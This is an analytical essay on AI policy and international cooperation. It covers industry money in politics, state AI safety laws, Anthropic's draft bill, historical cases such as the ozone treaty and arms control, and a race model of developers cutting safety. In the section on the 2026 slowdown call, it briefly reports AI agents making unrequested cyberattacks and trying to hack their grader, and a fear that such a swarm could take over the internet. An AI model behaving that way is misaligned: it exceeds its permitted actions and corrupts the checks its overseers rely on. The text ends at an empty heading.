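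Older research gives some reason to doubt that donations buy votes in Congress. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviews about 40 studies of how campaign contributions affected legislators' votes. In roughly three-quarters of the results, the effect was statistically insignificant or the opposite of what was expected. But these studies would miss a donor's influence on which bills reach a vote and on what those bills contain.

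### Public opinion and state laws

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. If public opinion directly decided policy, Congress would probably have passed strict rules already.

Voters, however, must use a single vote to judge a candidate on every subject. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but even more named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. A donor whose business depends on AI law can reward or punish a candidate solely for their position on it.

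In November, people in ten states voted directly on 41 local measures about data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. The voters resembled the players in Hauser's experiment, who preserved the pool when they could vote directly on how much to take. But a data centre's neighbours live with its noise and its demand for power and water, so these voters had more at stake than most citizens do in AI policy. The results should not be read as votes on catastrophic risk.

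State legislatures have passed AI safety laws even though much of the industry opposed them. The three main laws apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

| State | In force | Some of what large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
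| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 |

These laws count against a strong version of the capture account, but the industry's opposition did affect the content of some of them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that included cutting this maximum to $1 million. The law's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, so the reduced fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above it.

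A single national law overriding state laws could undo these gains by the industry's opponents. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a provision from a budget bill, but overriding state laws remains one of Leading the Future's main aims.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A company that supports regulation may still want to write it. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), under the draft the government could block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

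"Imminent" is a hard standard to meet for this kind of danger. A model that could help someone make a virus might cause no harm on the day of its release and lead to deaths two years later. A judge might also refuse to call a 1 per cent chance of disaster imminent, however large the disaster.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House, and would arguably make it harder than it is now to block a dangerous model's release. Hashim thinks the company's business interests outweighed its concern for safety, and fears that a weak law would prevent a stronger one from passing.

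Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to know what its published proposals would look like as a bill. He said the text did not contain everything Anthropic hoped to see in law, partly because some of the company's ideas, including those on slowing development, were too new. The company also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, objecting in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that people assume a bill circulated by a company is what the company is asking for, so a weak draft sets a low starting point for negotiations.

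The draft is what Stigler would predict, but it is also what a company might write if it believed only a modest bill could pass. Anthropic's later conduct should be more informative, because if Congress comes close to passing something stricter, the company will have to support it, oppose it or stay quiet.

### Where the capture account falls short

An industry with one common interest is easier to organise than one whose members disagree. AI companies fund opposing campaigns, so some of their spending cancels out. Their opposition is limited, though, because two developers can disagree about testing requirements and still both prefer one national law to fifty state ones. Fortune (2026) also notes that, by June, the two sides had fought directly only in Bores's election.

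Support for regulation also does not always fit Stigler's picture of companies that want to shut out competitors. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but not most start-ups, so the law is poorly suited to keeping new rivals out.

Money can also damage the candidates it supports. In March 2026 AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). Guardrails Alliance aims to make the industry's money "politically toxic". In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If voters punish candidates for accepting help, a large budget is worth less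 than Olson's arithmetic suggests, at least while the subject is in the news, but much lobbying concerns details that the news never covers.

Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the companies seeking lighter rules say fifty different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. Leading the Future also argues that regulation entrenches established companies, which is close to Stigler's view.

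The first of these reasons has some force. A developer sells the same model in every state, so conflicting requirements would be wasteful, and one large state could in effect set policy for the whole country. But this supports a single standard, which could be strict. The argument about China does favour lighter rules, if they would speed up American companies and if losing ground to China is the greater danger. A company would also find this argument convenient whether or not it believed it, as with the claim that a rival would launch the same product anyway.

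Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. Developers know best how their models behave, just as Exxon's scientists understood what burning oil would do to the climate. Rules written without developers' input could require useless tests or miss the real dangers. A legislature can get some of that knowledge without letting companies draft the law by requiring them to disclose test results, protecting whistleblowers and funding government experts who can check the companies' claims. Engineers may be the right people to estimate how likely a model is to help kill 50 people, but they have no special authority to decide whether 50 deaths is the right threshold.

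## When have states acted together against a global danger?

Governments have sometimes dealt with a global danger together, even though no authority could force them to and large companies profited from the danger. They protected the ozone layer, eradicated smallpox and scrapped most Cold War nuclear warheads. They have done much worse on climate change. To see why, it helps to compare who had to act in each case, what each of them gained by acting alone, whether others could see and punish a breach, and what the most powerful private interests wanted.

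### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans because they were cheap, non-flammable and non-toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade.

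The United States pushed hardest for deep cuts. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) explains this largely by what American officials thought their country would gain. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made these estimates, in 1985 dollars.

| | The US acts alone | All countries take part |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the US | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the US | $21 billion | $21 billion |
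| Benefit per dollar spent | $65 | $170 |

The benefits came mainly from preventing skin cancer and cataracts, and their size is very uncertain. The EPA estimated that more than five million American deaths would be prevented by 2165, whereas a later estimate for the whole world, which ran only to 2060, was about 333,500. But even if the EPA's estimate of the benefits of the United States acting alone was 60 times too high, the cuts would still have paid for themselves.

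The United States still needed a treaty because other countries were using more and more CFCs. According to the EPA's forecasts of ozone loss, American action alone could achieve little in the long run.

| Year | No controls | The US acts alone | The treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Many other countries had less reason to act. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused over 90 per cent of the problem. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Rich countries later set up a fund, initially worth $400 million according to Sunstein, to help them switch to other chemicals.

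The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members. Suppose a country would save $100 million by not joining but lose $5 million in trade with each member. It will stay out while the treaty has fewer than 20 members and join once it has more. Each new member raises the cost of staying out, so a country that expects most others to join should join too, as in a stag hunt.

Cheating on the CFC ban was possible but hard to hide for long, because CFCs mix into the air and scientists can measure them far from the source. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2013. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

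### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont sold about a quarter of the world's CFCs, worth $600 million a year. In the 1970s it campaigned against regulation, and one of its executives told senators that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". In a 1986 position statement, DuPont explained that it had expected any damage to be gradual, so there would be time to finish the research before regulating. That September it endorsed international limits. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* that the company promised in March 1988 to stop making the most damaging CFCs, three weeks after its chairman had refused to.

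The company said it had simply followed the science. A panel organised by NASA had just found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and a DuPont official told Congress that nobody discussed money in the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, think the science mattered but that DuPont had made the important choice in 1986, when it also had good commercial reasons:

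- CFCs had become a poor business. American consumers had turned against spray cans that contained them, and in 1978 the government banned most of these cans. Factories then had too much capacity, and prices stagnated.
- DuPont expected to sell substitutes for five to ten times as much, with few competitors able to make them. Nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal and cheap.
- EPA officials were calling for an immediate cut of 85 per cent. The treaty's 50 per cent was milder, and it bound DuPont's European rivals too.

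Higher prices for the chemicals barely affected the price of a refrigerator, so customers had little reason to object. The ban therefore had the political advantage Olson described, because a few producers would gain a lot while millions of buyers would each lose a little. The British government resisted strict controls while the country's largest producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, opposed them, and accepted them after the company saw that it too could sell substitutes.

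Consumers and regulators had damaged DuPont's CFC business years before the company changed its mind, so DuPont wasn't solely responsible for the treaty. It also didn't get everything it wanted afterwards, because Congress taxed its windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of its substitutes.

Every country has ratified the protocol, and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by over 95 per cent by the time Sunstein wrote. The ozone hole over Antarctica still varies with the weather. WMO (2026), the UN's meteorological agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, attributes mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around the pole. A 2022 UN assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover over most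 of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

### Smallpox and the last country

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate the disease. Serious work began only in 1967, after member states approved the budget by two votes. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the campaign, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

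The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid two-thirds. According to the WHO's history of the campaign, eradication saved the world an estimated $1.4 billion a year, enough to repay the cost in under three months. The United States had been spending some $150 million a year to protect itself from a disease it no longer had, so self-interest is probably enough to explain its support. It is more surprising that the WHO struggled to raise its small budget from rich countries that had so much to gain, although free riding would explain it.

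Barrett uses smallpox eradication as an example of a good that depends on the weakest effort. In 1967 smallpox was still spreading in 31 countries and territories. If each had had an independent 98 per cent chance of stopping it, the chance that all would succeed would have been only about 53 per cent (0.98³¹). The big savings came only at the end, because countries had to keep vaccinating travellers and children until the virus was gone everywhere.

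The last country with a disease may also have the least reason to eliminate it. In Ethiopia, one of the last places with smallpox, the common strain killed only about one patient in a hundred, and the government was more worried about malaria. Stopping transmission there was worth far more to the rest of the world than to Ethiopia, so it made sense for outsiders to pay. The last natural case occurred in neighbouring Somalia in October 1977.

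Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It caused an obvious rash and had no animal host. A single dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat gave lasting protection. No powerful industry depended on the disease. Governments began a similar campaign against polio in 1988 and hoped to finish by 2000, but the wild virus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. Most people infected with polio have no symptoms, so the virus can spread for months before health workers detect it.

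The two superpowers did all this during the Cold War without becoming one agent with a common aim. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, the Soviet Union was producing smallpox virus as a weapon while it helped to wipe out the disease.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

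For a country without nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks like a stag hunt, since most governments would want the weapons only if a neighbour was building them, and inspections can reassure them that none is. The treaty appealed to the United States and the Soviet Union because it let them keep their own nuclear weapons while limiting how many other countries had them.

It is hard to know how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Many members never wanted them, and others relied on American protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up secret programmes in the 1970s, and threats from their protector may have influenced them more than their treaty obligations. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built weapons. North Korea left in 2003 and tested its first bomb three years later, despite sanctions.

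The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026, a drop of over 80 per cent. Only two governments had to act, since they owned nearly all the weapons. Both had far more than they could use, so each saved money by scrapping old ones, even if the other didn't. Assurance was enough to get large cuts from these rivals, which no longer wanted a war. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

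Arms manufacturers lost little, because governments were scrapping old warheads while ordering new missiles and submarines. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. To win Senate support for it, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year to check its numbers, but Russia stopped admitting inspectors during the war in Ukraine and suspended its participation in 2023.

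New START expired in February 2026, and Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that no treaty now limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, for the first time in decades. They mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits, and the American government wants a new agreement to include China.

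On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no plans for arms-control talks. The five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010, but the Arms Control Association says it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

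China has long refused such talks because its arsenal is far smaller, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026). Adding a third power also makes it harder to find numbers that everyone accepts. Suppose the United States insisted on at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insisted on at least as many as the United States. Russia would then need at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, which is possible only if China has none. Some American strategists want forces large enough to deter both rivals at once, though that need not mean matching their combined total.

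The cuts were an achievement, but the remaining weapons could still kill a large part of the world's population. Both sides could give up surplus warheads with little risk to their security, but giving up the ones they rely on for deterrence would be much harder, because a rival that secretly kept a few could gain an enormous advantage.

### Why climate agreements changed form

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 copied some of Montreal's approach by setting numerical limits for rich countries but not poorer ones. Shogren (1999), in *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto*, compared the protocol to turning a battleship "on a dime with a third of the crew onboard".

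The American government reached a very different conclusion about Kyoto. Sunstein reports that influential studies put the treaty's cost to the United States far above its benefit, even if every other party complied. The treaty also set no limits for China, which would soon become the largest emitter. The United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it but announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far off its target, and suffered no penalty. Several European countries that had called American fears about ozone exaggerated now led the demand for cuts in greenhouse gases.

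Sunstein says that the perceived costs and benefits mattered, whether or not the studies were right. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer who replied to him, argues that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change. He also thinks Sunstein underrates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. This second point is hard to dispute, since replacing CFCs meant changing a handful of chemicals, while greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, steelworks, farms and forests. DuPont could also hope to sell a more expensive substitute for CFCs, but the oil companies had no comparable product ready to sell.

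Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. It must submit a new one every five years and report its progress, but it faces no penalty for missing a target. These terms brought in almost every country, including China and the United States, but they also let governments promise little more than they were willing to do anyway. The United States left for the second time in January 2026.

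The UN Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report 2025 put greenhouse gas emissions at a record 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024. It projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges, compared with the Paris Agreement's aim of staying well below 2°C. Projections have improved from 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. It is unclear how much of that improvement is due to Paris, because the cost of solar power also fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. Cheap solar panels make it worthwhile for a country to cut emissions whatever others do, just as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals made it worthwhile to phase those chemicals out.

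### What the successes had in common

| | Ozone layer | Smallpox | Nuclear weapons | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | A few producing countries, then all users | Every country with the disease | Two states for the cuts, many for non-proliferation | All large economies |
| Gain from acting alone | Very large for the US | Local protection, but vaccination had to continue | Savings from scrapping surplus weapons | Often thought smaller than the cost |
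| Could others see a breach? | Usually | Yes | Usually for missiles, less so for secret programmes | Mostly |
| What followed a breach | Loss of trade | Outside help | Sanctions, or a renewed build-up | Very little |
| Powerful private interests | Came to favour a ban | Hardly any opposed it | Kept their orders for new weapons | Fossil fuel producers resisted |

In all three successes, at least one powerful state expected to gain much more than it gave up, and no strong industry still had much to lose by the time governments agreed. Others could also usually tell whether a country was doing its part. Punishment seems to matter less than one might expect, since the smallpox campaign punished no one and instead paid or persuaded the countries with the least to gain.

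Four cases can't prove that these conditions are necessary, especially since their outcomes were already known when they were chosen. Policy can also create or strengthen the conditions. American regulators weakened the industry's interest in CFCs, the ozone fund made cuts affordable for poor countries, and the trade restrictions made joining the treaty worthwhile. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that would profit from a rule and forming coalitions of "the green and the greedy". In 1997 they doubted that this would work well for the climate, because the costs of cutting emissions fall on a few industries while the benefits are spread over everyone. The prospects for such a coalition have since improved, because solar manufacturers profit from emissions cuts.

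### Humanity or a few great powers?

These successes are more simply explained by the interests of a few powerful states, which found cooperation worthwhile and brought the others along, than by a decision of humanity as a whole. Sunstein writes that the United States behaved over both ozone and climate like a self-interested individual who weighs costs and benefits. That explains why it led on ozone and held back on climate, which would be strange if humanity had decided to protect its atmosphere. It also explains why limits on nuclear weapons could lapse as soon as one government lost interest.

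The simpler explanation is incomplete, because American officials also gave real weight to people who would be born long after they had left office, though they counted only Americans. The EPA's figures included deaths up to 2165, which would have been worth almost nothing at a high discount rate.

The ozone treaty also created something that looks a little like a group agent. Its members meet every year and can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries. The new limits bind even members that voted against them. Within three years, the members went from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to abolish them. Some of the replacements, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in Kigali in 2016 the members agreed to phase those down too, though that change binds only countries that ratify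 it. The members can therefore form a common aim, learn and change course, all of which Pettit requires of an agent, but only on one family of chemicals.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement may show whether states can act together against a global danger without the most powerful one. Governments adopted it in May 2025 without the United States, which has since left the WHO. They left the hardest question to a separate annex: how countries that share samples of dangerous viruses will get a share of the vaccines made from them. Poorer countries want that share guaranteed before they hand over samples, which drug companies want to obtain without giving away too much vaccine. Participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 per cent of their pandemic production, at least half of it free. The agreement does not yet bind anyone, because no country can sign it until governments have adopted the annex,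 and it then needs 60 ratifications.

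## Can rival AI developers slow down together?

The ozone treaty needed only a few producing countries at first, and the largest maker of CFCs had switched from opposing limits to supporting them before governments signed it. Conditions for advanced AI seem similar. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, and in September 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that they should slow down. Nearly three months later, one company has delayed its next model by at least six weeks and six have promised to hire auditors, but they have not agreed on a common limit on how fast they develop AI.

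### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful rival teams would be if each wanted to build a transformative AI first. Each of n teams is assigned a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

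A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions, because skipping all of them adds only one point to a team's score.

Suppose there are five teams, e is 1, µ is 2, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all are fully careful, each has a 20 per cent chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. It also adds one point to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, but that is a fifth of cases, so it loses only 0.2 points on average. Every team therefore cuts its safety. Winning is worth less as safety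 falls, and the teams stop at a safety level of 0.4, where the gain from cutting another point (half of 0.4) equals the 0.2-point loss. The chance of disaster is then 60 per cent.

With two teams, each would have won half the time anyway, so it loses 0.5 points from an extra point of risk. This loss cancels the gain, so both stay fully careful. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ/(en) is more than 1.

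Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
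| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams that are more hostile to each other place more value on beating a rival. When there are more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Knowledge of capabilities does harm because some teams learn that they have to take risks to win, and a team that knows it is weak cuts its safety the most. If all capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of hostility.

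For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To catch up, the second team would have to lower its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. It has no reason to try, because letting the leader win gives it the same payoff (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it. With a lead of 0.1, the leader could choose a safety level of at most 0.2.

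There are exceptions. When µ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two (a risk of 4.0 per cent against 4.7 per cent), because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When both µ and e are low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

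### When a promise would be enough

These results depend heavily on assuming a single winner. AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another and shared the market, so coming second has not been a disaster for them. The assumption fits better if a self-improving AI could give its owner a lead that nobody could close. If every powerful system is dangerous, the losers' carelessness matters too, and the model understates the risk. The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger they are creating, but real developers disagree about this, and the most optimistic may take the least care.

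The teams in the model also cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust, sharing technology or merging could reduce the danger, and that teams could agree to be more careful than they would be under competition. Whether such an agreement would need enforcing can depend on the number of teams. In the example with two teams who know nothing about capabilities, neither gains by cutting safety if the other is fully careful, so mutual assurance would be enough, as in a stag hunt. With five teams, each would gain by breaking the agreement. If the other four were fully careful, a team would do best to lower its own safety to about 70 per cent, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.2 to about 0.245.

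Five such teams would need someone to check on them and penalise breaches. The inspectors would also have to be discreet, because in most versions of the model, telling a team that its rival was close behind would make the race more dangerous.

### The call of 12 September

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Mok (2026) in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

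Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like this could take over the entire internet.

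He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
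- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require those rivals to take it too. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not propose that companies stop training models.

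By that evening, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies in the race, so it can profit from a faster race whoever wins. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement among the major developers rare, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

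### How much time does a lead buy?

Amodei wants to slow down without giving up America's lead over China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic has also argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should mainly avoid wasting it.

American companies' lead over China limits how much time they can gain by slowing down alone. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Amodei says they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Suppose the lead is nine months, and American developers work at half speed while Chinese ones carry on as before. After 18 months the Americans have made nine months' progress, the Chinese have made 18, and they are level. The slowdown has delayed American progress by nine months, the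 length of the lead. A gentler slowdown would make the lead last longer, but the total delay by the time it ran out would still be nine months.

Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" to make AI safer. By his own figures, the lead over China could provide a year at most, so he needs either a longer lead or an agreement with China. He proposes tighter export controls on chips to lengthen the lead, but these could make an agreement harder to reach. In the race model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so if export controls doubled both the lead and the enmity between the two countries, the leader would be no more careful than before.

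The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If Chinese developers depend on American models that much, slower American releases would slow them too, and the American lead would last longer.

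Amodei's critics disagree about what a lead in AI is worth. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks the United States should not slow down at all. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not fully supported his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, he adds, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it.

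Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks this lead is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires China's cooperation. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

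Much of this dispute is about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. The United States might manage it alone if a year of extra work is enough, but if it takes ten years, even twice the present lead would be too short.

### Act alone or wait for a law?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. The race model suggests why a company might refuse even if it wanted everyone to slow down. In the example with five teams at a safety level of 0.4, suppose only one team becomes fully careful. Its chance of winning falls from 20 to about 3 per cent, while the chance of disaster falls only from 60 to 58 per cent. If all five became fully careful, the danger would disappear and each would still have a 20 per cent chance of winning.

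Sacks's challenge is stronger for measures that do little to weaken a company's competitive position, such as admitting evaluators. It is also stronger for a company that is well ahead, because it can slow down somewhat before anyone overtakes it.

The companies could not count on the government to hold them all to a slowdown. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. But his administration was willing to intervene in the industry. According to Parekh, it had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June.

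Competition law was another obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a court might treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement even if the motive was safety. The subscribers would have to show that the companies had made an agreement, because four executives can express the same opinion without making one.

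Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to organise the talks. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators.

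The critics have a point, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also use the meetings to divide up the market or keep out smaller rivals. But fear of an antitrust lawsuit could stop them from making an agreement that would benefit everyone. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem, since companies wouldn't need to make a deal with each other. Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from delaying its own models, so it cannot explain why each has done so little on its own.

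Investors' money may be a better explanation. Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share, and by the end of its first day it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. OpenAI has delayed its own public offering. If a six-week delay postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, and investors required a return of 10 per cent a year, the company would lose about 1.1 per cent of its value, or $19 billion. It could lose much more if a rival used those weeks to overtake it.

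Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced such a delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). One morning's trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence that investors accept such delays, and they may have thought this one was too short to matter.

### The White House accord

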